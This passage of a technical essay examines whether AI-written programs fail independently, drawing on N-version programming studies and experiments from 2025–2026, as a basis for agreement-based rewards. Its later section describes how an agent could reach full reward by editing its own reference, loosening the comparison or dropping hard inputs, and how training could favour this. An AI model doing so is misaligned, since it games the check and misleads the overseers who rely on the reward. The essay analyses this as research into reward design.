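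The Hong Kong data also allow a rough check of independence. Only four programs failed at all, and one of them failed just twice. For each pair of the other three, multiplying the two failure rates gives the number of joint failures to expect:

| Pair of programs | Expected if independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| 22 and 34 | 8 | 25 |
| 29 and 34 | 37 | 32 |
| 22 and 29 | 17 | 0 |
| Total | 63 | 57 |

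The total is close to what independence predicts, although two of the three pairs are far from their predicted values. This is weak evidence because so few programs were faulty, but it supports Knight and Leveson's caution about extending their result to other problems. Every joint failure involved program 34, in which the students had hardcoded an intermediate result to suit one test case.

Shared faults were much more common before the acceptance test. One display error appeared in 13 of the 34 programs. Four Hong Kong teams forgot to reduce the sensor readings to 12 bits, a mistake that 11 teams in the NASA project had made 17 years earlier, in another country and another programming language. The good results of the Hong Kong project depended on about 1,200 tests that removed such faults first. A reward that relies only on agreement with a reference has no separate test to remove them.

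### Correct programs that disagree

Comparison can also fail when neither program contains a mistake. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson showed in *The consistent comparison problem in N-version software* (1989) that this can happen whenever a program decides by comparing numbers of limited precision. Computers round most decimal numbers, and two correct ways to calculate the same quantity can round differently. The difference is usually too small to matter, but near a threshold it can change the decision.

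The smallest circle enclosing the points (0,0), (10,0) and (5,1) has a radius of exactly 5. Suppose two programs test whether the points fit in a circle of radius 5. One halves the distance between the outer points, gets 5 and answers "yes". The other uses a longer formula, gets 5.000000000000001 and answers "no". Both calculations are accurate to 15 digits. Comparing the outputs with a numerical tolerance does not help, because the outputs are "yes" and "no".

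Rounding before the decision only moves the disagreement to other inputs. If both programs round the radius to three decimal places, they agree on this triangle. But for a circle with a true radius of 5.0005, one program may round down to 5.000 and accept, while the other rounds up to 5.001 and rejects. Brilliant and colleagues proved that no rounding scheme can guarantee consistent results. If accepting and rejecting lead to different calculations, the final outputs may be completely different, and a vote may produce no majority even though every program is correct.

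The usual remedy is to have the programs vote on the calculated number before any of them acts on it. Bishop notes that voting this way requires all the programs to calculate the same intermediate values in the same order, which can make their designs more alike. Many control systems don't need the vote because a brief disagreement is harmless. In a real launch interceptor, new radar data would arrive moments later and resolve the disagreement.

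No one reviews the result of an agreement reward, so under the all-or-nothing rule, one borderline input is enough to give a correct solution a score of 0. Coarse inputs make borderline cases more likely. Knight and Leveson's radar coordinates were multiples of 0.1, and points on such a grid often lie at exactly equal distances or form exact right angles. A harness can discard inputs on which the reference's calculated value is very close to a threshold, but this also removes the tests that would catch a solution that uses "less than" where the specification requires "less than or equal to".

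## Do programs written by different AI models fail independently?

Coding agents can write the same program many times at little cost, so researchers have begun to repeat the N-version experiments with language models in place of programmers. Models from rival companies could easily be more alike than two students, because they learn from much of the same public code. Three experiments from 2026 tested whether programs written by models fail independently on short, well-defined tasks. In all three, programs usually failed together more often than chance would explain, but the size of the effect varied widely between tasks and models.

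### Repeating the 1986 experiment

Ron and colleagues gave coding agents the original Launch Interceptor specification word for word. They ran 23 models in five agent products (Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, Gemini and OpenCode) and asked each model to write the program in Pascal, Python and Rust, for 69 attempts in total. The agents also received 15 examples of inputs with correct outputs and a function for comparing decimal numbers, but no hints about algorithms.

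As in 1986, a program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the main run. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed, 12 never produced the required program, five produced a program that crashed at once, and four produced one that gave a wrong output. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?*, a blog post about the experiment, notes that the agents had no chance to repair a program that failed these tests.

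Ron and colleagues then ran the 48 programs on the same million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a reference program in Python. Twenty-seven programs never failed. The average was 387 failures per million inputs, compared with 700 for the students' programs in 1986. Shape of Code warns against concluding that agents write more reliable code than people, because later experiments with human programmers also had much lower error rates than the 1986 experiment.

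On 429 inputs, at least two programs failed. The formula that Knight and Leveson used gives an expected 115.36 such inputs if the programs fail independently, and a *z* of 29.20, which again rejects independence decisively. The result is the same within each language:

| Programs | Number | Joint failures expected | Joint failures observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 48 | 115.36 | 429 |
| Python | 18 | 23.97 | 419 |
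| Rust | 17 | 4.91 | 419 |
| Pascal | 13 | 2.70 | 419 |

### One mistake in 18 programs

Most of the faulty programs went wrong on two of the specification's 15 conditions, numbers 9 and 14, which both test whether three points fit inside a circle. The common mistake was the circumcircle error. One program by Claude Sonnet 4.5 sensibly checks first that no two points are further apart than the circle's diameter, but then calculates the circumcircle anyway.

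The published figures are detailed enough to work out how often each program failed. One set of counts reproduces the average, the upper percentiles, the expected joint failures and the results of voting:

| Failures in a million runs | Number of programs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 27 |
| 10 | 2 |
| 419 | 16 |
| 434 | 1 |
| 970 | 1 |
| 10,469 | 1 |

By this reconstruction, 16 programs (eight in Rust, four in Python and four in Pascal) failed on exactly the same 419 inputs. The Rust programs failed only on the two circle conditions, so the circle error is almost certainly the cause. The programs with 970 and 10,469 failures were also wrong on these 419 inputs, so 18 of the 48 programs (37.5%) failed on every one of them. In 1986, the most widespread similar fault appeared in four of 27 programs (15%). The remaining ten joint failures came from the two programs with ten failures each.

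The 200 acceptance tests had little chance of catching the circle error, because a program that fails on 419 inputs in a million passes them all 92% of the time. The masking that Bishop described usually hides the error. Condition 9 holds if any suitable group of three points is too spread out to fit in the circle, so a program that wrongly decides one group doesn't fit still gives the right answer if another group really doesn't.

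Leaving out one very unreliable program, there were 429 joint failures, 14 times the roughly 31 that independence predicts. Including that program leaves the observed number at 429 but lowers the ratio to 3.7, because the program failed 10,469 times and its failures would often coincide with others by chance. Comparing 3.7 with the ratio of about ten found in 1986 is therefore misleading.

### Two readings of the specification

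The programs also disagreed about conditions 3 and 10, which concern the angle formed by three points. A program can test whether the interior angle is less than π − ε, where ε is supplied with the input, or whether the angle on the other side is greater than π + ε. These tests are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but they can give different results because the comparison function treats numbers as equal when they differ by a small proportion of their size, and so tolerates larger differences between larger numbers.

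Suppose the relative tolerance is one part in a million, ε is 1 and the interior angle is 0.000003 below its threshold of about 2.14. The tolerance at that threshold is about 0.000002, so a program that uses the interior angle treats it as smaller than the threshold and finds that the condition holds. The outer angle is 0.000003 above its threshold of about 4.14, where the tolerance is about 0.000004. A program that uses the outer angle therefore treats it as equal to the threshold and finds that the condition does not hold.

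Ron and colleagues marked programs from Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview wrong for using the outer angle, because the reference program uses the interior angle. They also say that the specification is ambiguous on this point. If the reference had used the outer angle, the Gemini programs would have passed and programs that use the interior angle would have failed on the same inputs. In this case, an agreement reward would penalise a defensible solution for using a different angle from the reference.

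Ron and colleagues conclude that the agents' faults come from a small set of weaknesses in the specification. This explanation fits the angle conditions better than the circle conditions, where the requirement is clear and the programs got the geometry wrong. Some of the rarer faults were also plain mistakes, such as measuring the distance to a line segment when the specification asks for the distance to an infinite line. A clearer specification would prevent the disagreement about angles, but an agent could still choose the wrong circle. Shape of Code says people often suspect that a shared specification causes common mistakes, but reports no known published study that tests this.

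### What the overlap means for a reference

The 48 programs form 1,128 pairs. In 210 of these, both programs were faulty, and in 121 of the 210 they failed on exactly the same inputs. Now suppose that an agreement reward uses one of the 48 programs as the solution and another, drawn at random, as the reference. If the solution is faulty, arithmetic on the published figures gives these probabilities:

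| The reference program | Probability |
|---|---|
| Never failed | 57.4% |
| Failed on exactly the same inputs as the solution | 24.5% |
| Failed on a different set of inputs, with or without some overlap | 18.0% |

There are 987 ways to combine one of the 21 faulty solutions with one of the 47 other programs as its reference. Each of the 121 pairs counts twice, since either program can be the solution, which gives 242 of 987, or 24.5%. This average covers solutions with very different chances of getting a reference with the same failures. The chance is 32% for a solution from the group of 16 and zero for the three programs with 434, 970 and 10,469 failures.

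The same figures show how far to trust a match. In 351 pairs, neither program ever failed. In another 121, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. If those 121 pairs also gave the same outputs, then 472 pairs agreed on all million inputs, and both programs were faulty in 26% of them. A program drawn at random had a 44% chance of being faulty, so perfect agreement on a million inputs would have reduced that chance only to 26%.

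Agreement on a single random input is more reassuring because most faults seldom cause failures. On average, one program failed on 387 inputs per million, and two programs failed together on about 57. If all those joint failures produced identical outputs, a match would reduce the chance of error to about a seventh of a single program's failure rate. If failures were independent, the average pair would have failed together on only about 0.1 inputs per million.

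Two programs can fail on the same input and still produce different outputs. A program fails on an input if any of its 241 yes/no values is wrong, so the two programs could have different values wrong, and comparing their outputs would then reveal the problem. Programs that share the circle error would probably produce identical outputs. Each condition is either met or not, so two programs that get the same condition wrong give the same wrong value, and the specification determines how the later values follow from the conditions. Their outputs might still differ if one program had the error only in condition 9 and the other only in condition 14.

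### What voting removed

Ron and colleagues also formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and counted a failure whenever at least two members were wrong. The average number of failures fell from 387.44 for a single program to 130.99 for a group. Sixty-eight percent of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. They call these results the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is a useful engineering strategy.

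The reconstructed counts show where the improvement came from:

| Average failures in a million runs | One program | Majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| On the 419 inputs where 18 programs fail | 157.1 | 131.0 |
| On all other inputs | 230.3 | 0.03 |
| Total | 387.4 | 131.0 |

Voting eliminated nearly all the failures unique to one program, most of which came from the worst program, but only a sixth of the failures on inputs that expose the circle error. If the same programs had failed independently, the average group would have failed about 0.3 times in a million runs. Voting reduced failures by a factor of three here, compared with a factor of more than 15 in the 1986 experiment.

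Voting still gives an engineer who would otherwise pick one program at random a threefold improvement and protection against a very bad choice. The result is less encouraging for training, because the errors that survive a vote are shared by many programs. Programs with these errors would keep earning reward, so training would make the errors more common.

### Twelve models on contest problems

The Launch Interceptor experiment covers one specification, and each combination of model and language produced only one program, so it cannot show how often a single model repeats its own mistake. A larger experiment from July 2026 used 224 programming-contest problems, twelve models, five languages and three styles of prompt. For each problem, each model wrote five programs for every combination of language and prompt, making 900 attempts per problem.

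The researchers discarded the 40.8% of programs that failed at least one of three basic tests. Another 40.2% passed every test, and the remaining 19.0% were partly correct. For each problem, the researchers compared which tests each pair of partly correct programs failed. A pair's similarity score is 0 when the two programs share as many failures as they would if each program's failures fell on tests at random, and positive when they share more.

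Suppose two programs each fail three of a problem's ten ordinary tests. If each program's failures were spread at random, the two would share 0.9 failures on average, with a standard deviation of 0.7. Sharing all three would be three standard deviations above the average and would happen with a probability of 1 in 120.

The average score was 2.04. For a typical problem, 65.9% of pairs shared significantly more failures than chance predicts. On edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size, the average score was 3.39 and the share of such pairs was 71.78%. Part of the rise in the score may come from having more tests, because a score of this kind grows with the number of tests even if the programs are no more alike. Each problem had ten ordinary tests and about 21 edge cases, and that difference alone would raise the score from 2.04 to about 3.

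The random baseline also treats all tests as equally hard, so some of the overlap may come from the varying difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee described. The researchers read about 650 of the partly correct programs by hand to see which mistakes caused the overlap.

The programs shared mistakes even where their failures looked varied. One problem was to determine whether certain values on a grid are connected. The 34 partly correct programs for it failed in 16 different patterns, but most made the same mistake of relying on overall quantities, such as the size of the grid, and ignoring where the values were. Comparing outputs can catch such a mistake on some inputs, because the mistake does not affect every program in the same way.

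On problems where the programs failed in the same way, the cause was often an algorithm too slow to finish in time on large inputs. On one problem, four models wrote 209 of the 254 programs with this fault. Such failures matter less for an agreement reward because two programs that time out don't return wrong answers that could match. The harness can detect the failure unless it treats two errors as equal outputs. The reported correlations therefore overstate how often an agreement reward would accept a shared failure.

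### Changing the model, the language or the prompt

To measure the benefit of voting, the researchers asked what fraction of the improvement expected under independence it delivered. For example, if each program is right on 90% of tests, a majority of three independent programs would be right on 97.2%. A fraction of 0.43 would mean that voting gained 3.1 of the possible 7.2 percentage points. They calculated this for groups of programs that had something in common and for groups that mixed at least two models, languages or prompts:

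| | Three programs, same | Three programs, mixed | Five programs, same | Five programs, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Language | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Prompt | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.44 |

Across all groups combined, the fraction was 0.43 with three programs and 0.44 with five, so adding two programs barely moved the result closer to independence. Average reliability rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five.

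Changing the model helped most. When all five programs came from one model, voting achieved only 0.24 of the possible gain. Each of the twelve models did better in groups of three with other models than with copies of itself. The choice of which models to combine also mattered. GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash had the least similar failures of any pair, with a score of 0.80. Voting among five programs from these two models achieved 0.69 of the possible gain. For two of the weakest models, groups of five did worse than a single program.

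Combining the best model with a good partner did not beat using the best model alone. Groups that combined GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-OSS were right on 97% of tests, while GPT-OSS alone was right on 98%. A weaker reference can still reveal some of a stronger model's mistakes, but it will also mark some of that model's correct answers as wrong.

The prompt made almost no difference to which inputs a program got wrong. One style asked for the program, another asked the model to reason step by step, and a third asked for an unconventional solution. Programs written with the same prompt had a similarity score only 0.03 higher than programs written with different prompts. The gap between programs from the same model and programs from different models was 0.36 on ordinary tests and 0.78 on edge cases.

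The Launch Interceptor programs allow a similar comparison, though only among pairs in which both were faulty. The figures for programs in the same language come from subtraction:

| Pairs of faulty programs | Number | Failed on exactly the same inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Same agent product | 52 | 65% |
| Different agent products | 158 | 55% |
| Same language | 64 | 63% |
| Different languages | 146 | 55% |

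Neither change made the failures much more independent. The eleven programs written with Codex never failed, and any of them would have exposed the circle error if used as the reference. But nobody could have known this without first checking the programs against a trusted one.

*Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles for Code Generation and Repair* (2025) also found that models tend to converge on the same incorrect program, and calls this the "popularity trap". Mixing models can still help. In *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation*, Wei, Dong and colleagues (2026) observed that one model's programs often agree on a wrong solution, so they estimated correctness from agreement across several models instead. This method improved prediction accuracy by 53.4% when they allowed very few wrong programs to pass.

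Evidence conflicts on whether better models share fewer errors. In the twelve-model experiment, the failures of stronger models were less like those of other models. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that more accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. In one data set, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random.

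The two results are compatible because the contest experiment measured how often two programs fail on the same test, while the multiple-choice study measured how often two wrong answers are identical. Better models could fail together less often and still give the same wrong answer more often when they do. Mistakes in the answer key may also raise the measured agreement, since two accurate models would give the same correct answer and both be marked wrong. An agreement reward depends on both quantities, the *b* and *s* of the earlier formula, and no experiment here measured *s* directly for programs.

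### Programs that rarely fail

In *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026) studied pairs of programs and counted a failure only when both were wrong. An agreement reward is similar, because it can accept a wrong answer only if the reference is wrong too. They used three contest problems, 14 models, four languages and several temperatures (the setting that controls how much randomness a model uses when it writes). For comparison, they had thousands of programs that people had submitted to a contest website years earlier.

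Their measure is the failure rate of one program divided by the failure rate of a pair. If programs fail independently at rate *p*, a pair fails at rate *p*², so the ratio is 1/*p*. Almeida and colleagues discarded the least reliable programs until the average failure rate reached a chosen level, and then calculated the ratio:

| Problem | Average failure rate | Pairs written by people | Pairs written by models | If independent |
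|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3n+1 | 1 in 10,000 | 168 | 3,345 | 10,000 |
| Factors and Factorials | 1 in 100,000 | 2,093 | 1,206 | 100,000 |
| Factovisors | 1 in 100,000 | 212 | 119 | 100,000 |

Pairs of model-written programs did not fail independently on any of the three problems. Almeida and colleagues conclude that failures are still less correlated among model-written programs than among human-written ones, especially on 3n+1 and Factovisors. The evidence for Factovisors is mixed, because human-written pairs did better at the failure rate in the table, while model-written pairs did better at a failure rate of one in a million.

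The ratio can be high even when all faulty programs have the same fault, because it also depends on how rare faulty programs are. Suppose one program in 1,000 is faulty and all the faulty ones fail on exactly the same inputs. A pair then fails one-thousandth as often as a single program, so the ratio is 1,000. For the agents' Launch Interceptor programs, the ratio is only about 7, because more than a third of them had the circle error.

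The 3n+1 problem asks for the longest sequence produced by any starting number between two given values. On 3,725 of the 5,000 tests, people's programs failed 43% of the time, while programs from commercial models failed only about 2.5% of the time. The first value is larger than the second in exactly 3,725 of the 5,000 possible combinations, so many programmers had probably assumed that the smaller one always comes first. Commercial models usually avoided this mistake, perhaps because discussions of the problem have been online for years. Differences like this explain why pairing a human program with a model program often worked better than pairing two human programs or two model programs.

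Changing the language had a much larger effect here than in the other experiments, but the effect was inconsistent. On 3n+1, at a failure rate of 1 in 20,000, pairs of model-written programs, one in C++ and one in Java, had a ratio of 44,378. Independent programs would have a ratio of 20,000, so these pairs failed together less often than independent ones would. But on Factovisors, C++ and Java pairs had a ratio of 349 when written by models and 817 when written by people, compared with 10,000 for independent programs. Almeida and colleagues caution that very few programs are faulty at such low failure rates, so one kind of fault can determine the ratio.

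Raising the temperature increased the variety of failures among model-written programs on two of the three problems. On Factovisors, it also cut the number of usable programs almost in half, from 3,723 at the lowest setting to 1,964 at the highest. On Factors and Factorials, it changed almost nothing because most programs failed nearly all the tests.

### The models and references behind the results

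The twelve models in the contest experiment, including GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku, were mostly small or old by 2026. The researchers left out the largest models partly because of cost. They also removed problems that most programs solved or that most failed, so the failure rates do not describe contest problems in general. They argue that these problems are a best case for independence because the specifications are clear and each has one correct behaviour. Real projects with vaguer requirements could produce more shared misunderstandings. But they also give programmers more choices about how to solve a problem, which could make their failures more independent, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

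All three experiments count a program as failing when its output differs from an expected output, so they also depend on reference programs or answer files. In the twelve-model experiment, the expected outputs came from human-written programs, and the researchers checked the tests against three such programs per problem. Almeida and colleagues suspect that many model-written programs for Factors and Factorials used the right method but did not print their results in the exact format required. Two such programs with the same formatting error would produce the same output, and both would count as wrong.

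Ron and colleagues checked their Launch Interceptor reference program with 82 unit tests. Because 27 agent-written programs matched it on all one million inputs, they must share any error in the reference that those inputs could expose. Such a shared error is unlikely but possible, since 16 other programs from the same experiment all failed on exactly the same set of inputs.

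## One agent writes both programs

Programmers who have to write a fast, complicated program often write a slow, simple one too and check the first against the second. A coding agent can write both in one session, where everything it has read and written stays available to it. The two programs are then less independent than if the same model had written them in separate sessions. Programs from separate sessions already share mistakes, but within one session the agent also interprets the task once for both programs, writes the second with the first in view, and decides what to change when they disagree.

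### One reading of the task

The examples of the circle task so far have counted a point on the edge as inside the circle, but the word "contain" in the task could also be read to exclude the edge. For the points (0,0), (10,0) and (5,1) and a radius of 5, the answer is "yes" if the edge counts and "no" if it doesn't. An agent that decides the edge doesn't count will probably apply that rule in both programs, so both will answer "no". The same model might decide the other way in another session, and the different outputs would show that the specification needs clarifying.

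The angle conditions in the Launch Interceptor specification carry the same risk. If one agent had written both the solution and the reference for the experiment by Ron and colleagues, it could easily have used the same angle in both, and comparing the programs would not have revealed the ambiguity.

The difficulty function can be extended to cover this. Let *s* stand for how the agent has understood the task in a session, and let *d*(*x*|*s*) be the probability that a program written with that understanding fails on input *x*. Suppose that, for a given *s*, the two programs fail independently on each input. Then

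P(both fail) = (E[*d*])² + Var(*d*) + E[Var_s(*d*(*x*|*s*))]

The first two terms are the same as for programs drawn separately. The third is the variance in failure rate across understandings, averaged over the inputs. It is zero only if every understanding leads to the same failure rates.

Suppose the agent settles on the circumcircle in 30% of sessions and uses it in every program it writes in those sessions. On a flat triangle that exposes the error, two programs from separate sessions are both wrong 9% of the time, compared with 30% for two programs from the same session. Each program is wrong equally often in either case, but within one session a wrong solution always comes with a reference that makes the same mistake.

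### The first program is in view

A language model produces new text from everything earlier in the conversation, so a faulty first program can influence the second. For example, the faulty Pascal program that Ron and colleagues reproduce has a separate function for the circle test, CircleContainsThreePoints. An agent writing a second program in the same session could call this function, and both programs would then contain the same error.

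*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) measured a similar influence on tests, using five models and Python tasks from HumanEval+, MBPP and BigCodeBench.

1. Each model wrote ten programs for each task.
2. The researchers kept only programs that gave wrong outputs. They discarded any that crashed or failed more than half of the collection's own tests.
3. For each task, they chose the faulty program that failed the fewest tests, which left faults that were hard to find.
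4. A model wrote tests, either from the task description alone in a fresh conversation or with the faulty program in view.
5. A test detected the fault if it failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one.

Tests written first, from the description alone, detected 25% of the faults, compared with about 14% for tests written after the faulty code. The same models wrote both sets, so the gap comes from seeing the code.

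The researchers also tried three prompting styles that might have helped. In one, the model summarised the code in words before writing tests. In another, it reasoned step by step about the expected behaviour (chain of thought). In the third, it answered questions meant to expose mistakes in its tests and then corrected them (chain of verification). A further set-up imitated an ordinary coding session: the researchers inserted the faulty program as the model's own earlier reply and then asked for tests. The table gives the loss in detection, in percentage points, compared with tests written from the description alone:

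| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-5 mini | Llama 3.3 70B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description and code | 9.1 | 15.2 | 18.2 | 12.9 | 10.7 | 13.2 |
| Summary of the code | 11.4 | 17.5 | 20.7 | 15.3 | 12.8 | 15.5 |
| Chain of thought | 9.8 | 14.1 | 25.8 | 12.9 | 9.5 | 14.4 |
| Chain of verification | 7.6 | 16.0 | 16.7 | 15.3 | 11.3 | 13.4 |
| Same conversation | 10.6 | 13.8 | 17.7 | 13.6 | 7.9 | 12.7 |

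The means come from the figures for the five models. Konstantinou and colleagues report 13.4 for chain of thought and 11.7 for the same conversation, but these values don't change the conclusion. Every loss in the table is statistically significant, and no prompting style eliminated it.

Once the models could see the code, they made little use of the description. Adding the description to the code improved detection by only 1.9 points on average, and the gain was not significant for any model. On MBPP, the researchers made the descriptions vague in three ways. Tests written from the vague descriptions still detected 10.6 to 14.0 points more faults than tests written from the full description and the faulty code.

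Tests written from the description alone detected the most faults, even though they often had the lowest rate of triggering the fault, meaning that they less often used inputs on which the faulty and correct programs differ. Neither the number of tests nor the amount of code they ran explains why tests written with the code in view missed more faults. These results suggest that models with the code in view chose suitable inputs but recorded the faulty program's outputs as the expected ones, though Konstantinou and colleagues did not directly measure whether the expected outputs were correct.

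The study looked at test assertions, which state the expected output for particular inputs. No model wrote a full reference program, so applying the result to references is an inference. One reason to expect a similar effect is that a reference also supplies expected outputs, usually for inputs the harness chooses. The effect could be stronger if the agent copies the structure of its solution into the reference, or weaker if it chooses a slow method where the same mistake can't occur. The 14% and 25% apply only to hard faults in programs already known to be wrong, so they don't measure how often an agent's solution and reference share an error overall.

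Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026), in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, found an even larger gap between triggering faults and detecting them. Their generated tests triggered about a third of 6,066 hard faults in model-written code but detected only 1–2%. They then hid the code and had models write the expected outputs from the task description, which improved detection by around 6.6% on average. Hiding the code helps, but it can't correct a misreading of the description. The two studies come from overlapping groups at the University of Luxembourg, so they do not fully confirm each other.

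An earlier study, *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), gave eleven models a task description together with either correct or incorrect code. With correct code, 73.9% of the tests they wrote were right, compared with 47.1% with incorrect code. With the description alone, the figure was 72.4%, averaged over the three task collections. Correct code added 1.5 points and incorrect code took away 25.3, so on these averages, showing a model the code improves its tests only if the code is correct more than about 94% of the time.

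One of their results seems to contradict this. Replacing correct code with incorrect code lowered the accuracy of the tests by 17.1 points when the code came from elsewhere, but by only 8.5 points when the model had written it. This may be because a model that misreads a task writes wrong tests whether or not it sees its own faulty code. If so, the smaller drop isn't evidence that the model's tests and code fail independently. The figures also varied widely between the models tested, which included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and are now old.

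### Four ways to restore agreement

Suppose an agent has written a fast circle program with the circumcircle error. It then writes a slow reference that tries every centre on a grid with a spacing of 0.5 and returns "yes" if any centre is within the given radius of all three points. For (0,0), (10,0) and (5,1) with radius 6, the search tries the centre (5,0), which is at most 5 away from each point, and returns "yes". The fast program returns "no". The two programs agree on the other four inputs in the earlier table, so the pass-rate reward is 0.8.

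If the agent also controls the comparison and the input generator, it has at least four ways to raise the reward to 1:

| Repair | What the agent changes | Fast program on the disputed input |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the solution | Replaces the circumcircle with the smallest enclosing circle | Right |
| Change the reference | Replaces the grid search with the circumcircle calculation | Wrong, and the reference now agrees |
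| Loosen the comparison | Accepts any pair of answers when the points lie nearly in a line | Wrong, but the comparison accepts it |
| Drop the awkward inputs | Stops generating nearly flat triangles | Wrong, but no longer tested |

The last repair removes three of the five inputs, because those three use the flat triangle. The programs agree on the remaining two, so the pass rate is 2/2.

All four repairs can look reasonable. The usual circumcircle formula divides by a number proportional to the triangle's area, so very flat triangles cause rounding errors, and a programmer might well exclude them. The grid search can also give wrong answers. For (0,0), (6,0) and (3,4) with radius 3.125, the only centre that works is (3, 0.875), which is not on the grid, so the search wrongly returns "no". An agent that knows this might blame the reference for the disagreement over the flat triangle.

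That would be a mistake here. The grid search can miss a circle that fits, but it answers "yes" only when it has found one, so a "yes" is always right apart from rounding. If the reference also returned the centre it found, the agent could check the three distances and see which program was wrong.

An agent could make any repair in the table without breaking a rule. Editing a reference that someone else supplied so that it matches a wrong solution is tampering with the test, but an agent that makes the same edit to its own reference is debugging a file it is responsible for. The agent may sincerely believe that the circumcircle is correct, in which case a search for signs of deception would find nothing. A ban on editing the reference would also prevent the agent from correcting real mistakes in it.

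The reward is the same for every successful repair, but training can still favour the easiest. Suppose two of four attempts try to correct the solution and one succeeds, while the other two change the reference and both succeed. With all-or-nothing rewards of 1, 0, 1 and 1, GRPO gives each success an advantage of +0.58 and the failure −1.73. Both attempts that changed the reference become more likely, while the two that tried to correct the solution have an average advantage of −0.58.

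Even an agent that always tries to correct the faulty program will sometimes change the correct one instead. In the earlier example with independent errors, the solution is wrong on 20% of inputs and the reference on 10%, so exactly one is wrong on 26%. Suppose the agent settles every disagreement by changing one program to match the other, and identifies the faulty program with some fixed accuracy when exactly one is wrong. When both are wrong, they stay wrong.

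| | Solution wrong | Outputs match | Chance of error after a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 20% | 73% | 1.4% |
| After repair, faulty program identified 90% of the time | 4.6% | 100% | 4.6% |
| After repair, faulty program identified half the time | 15% | 100% | 15% |

Repair improves the solution in both cases, but a match after repair is weaker evidence than a match before it. The first comparison therefore contains information that the final one lacks. A harness would preserve this information if it saved both programs before any repair, along with the inputs on which they differed.

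Regression tests check that later changes do not break what already works. Many tools that generate them assume the current code is correct, so they revise or discard any test that fails on it without checking whether the code is at fault. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, studied the consequences by planting faults in 145 merged changes from three Python projects. They kept only the faults that the projects' own tests missed but another test could detect. They showed Claude Haiku 4.5 the code from before each change and the faulty code from after it, but not the correct version of the changed code. The model had up to six rounds to write a test that passed on the faulty code and covered the changed lines.

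| Result of the generated test | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes only on the faulty code | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Passes only on the correct code | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Passes on both | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Fails on both | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

Of the tests that could tell the two versions apart, 78% to 87% required the faulty behaviour. In one SciPy example, the planted fault inverted a check for a missing optimizer, so a default call raised an error. The generated test required that error, so it would fail once someone fixed the code.

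The revision rule explains part of the imbalance, since a test that passes on the faulty code cannot reveal the fault. The few tests that did reveal a fault were still failing when the six rounds ended, and ordinary tools would have discarded them. An agent follows much the same rule if it changes its reference program whenever the program's output differs from the solution's.

These tests also tended to last. Charoosaei and colleagues carried the faults and the tests that required them forward through the projects' later changes. Afterward, 83% to 91% of the tests still passed only on the faulty code, and nearly all the others had dropped out because developers had rewritten the relevant code. The projects' own tests later caught 36% of these faults in SciPy, but only 6% in Qiskit and 8% in pandas. The faults were artificial and only one model wrote the tests, so the exact rates may not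 apply to real mistakes or stronger models.

### When writing both programs helps

A slow reference can be easier to get right than the solution because it can follow the task description directly. The grid search checks whether any centre works, which is exactly what the circle task requires. It does this without working out which circle passes through which points, so an agent that wrongly relies on the circumcircle in its solution could still write the search correctly. The two programs' disagreement over the flat triangle would then expose the agent's mistake, provided the agent investigates before changing the reference.

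Writing down the expected behaviour can also help an agent before any programs are compared. In *TDD-Agent*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) asked three models to write tests before solving 224 programming problems. All three solved slightly more problems than with the same prompt minus the request for tests, with gains of 0.6 to 1.7 percentage points.

The same researchers built a system in which one agent writes tests for a function, writes the function, and may then revise both. They tried it on 455 functions from eight Python projects and graded the final code with the projects' own tests, which the agent never saw. The table shows the share of functions that passed:

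| | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code only, no revision | 68.4% | 73.6% | 53.0% |
| Code only, with revision | 72.1% | 81.5% | 54.1% |
| Tests first, no revision | 69.9% | 76.5% | 54.5% |
| Tests first, then only the code revised | 70.1% | 79.6% | 57.4% |
| Tests first, then both revised | 78.2% | 90.8% | 59.3% |

Letting the agent change its own tests gave the best result for every model. When the agent could not change them, two of the three models did worse than with no tests, presumably because some of the tests were wrong. A rule that freezes whatever the agent writes first would therefore hurt performance.

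Yu and colleagues also looked for cases in which the agent had changed correct code to pass a wrong test or discarded a valid test to fit wrong code. These made up less than 10% of the failed cases. If that limit holds for each model, such changes caused failures in at most about 2% of all the functions for GPT-5-mini, 1% for DeepSeek and 4% for Qwen.

The agent in this system had less reason to choose a bad repair than an agent with an agreement reward would have. It got no reward for passing its own tests, and when the code passed, it received a prompt suggesting stronger tests. Its grade came from other tests, which it could neither see nor edit. Under an agreement reward, an agent that could revise both sides in the same way could raise its own grade.

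*TestSuiteBench* (2026) also relied on outside material to find misunderstandings. Its developers had two agents produce a program and a set of tests from the same draft specification. They ran the new program against trusted tests, and the new tests against a trusted program and deliberately faulty ones. When they traced a failure to an ambiguity or contradiction in the draft, they had an agent revise that part. They repeated this until the specification accounted for fewer than 5% of the failures among the generated tests. An agent that checks its solution only against its own reference has no trusted program or tests to expose a misreading that both share.

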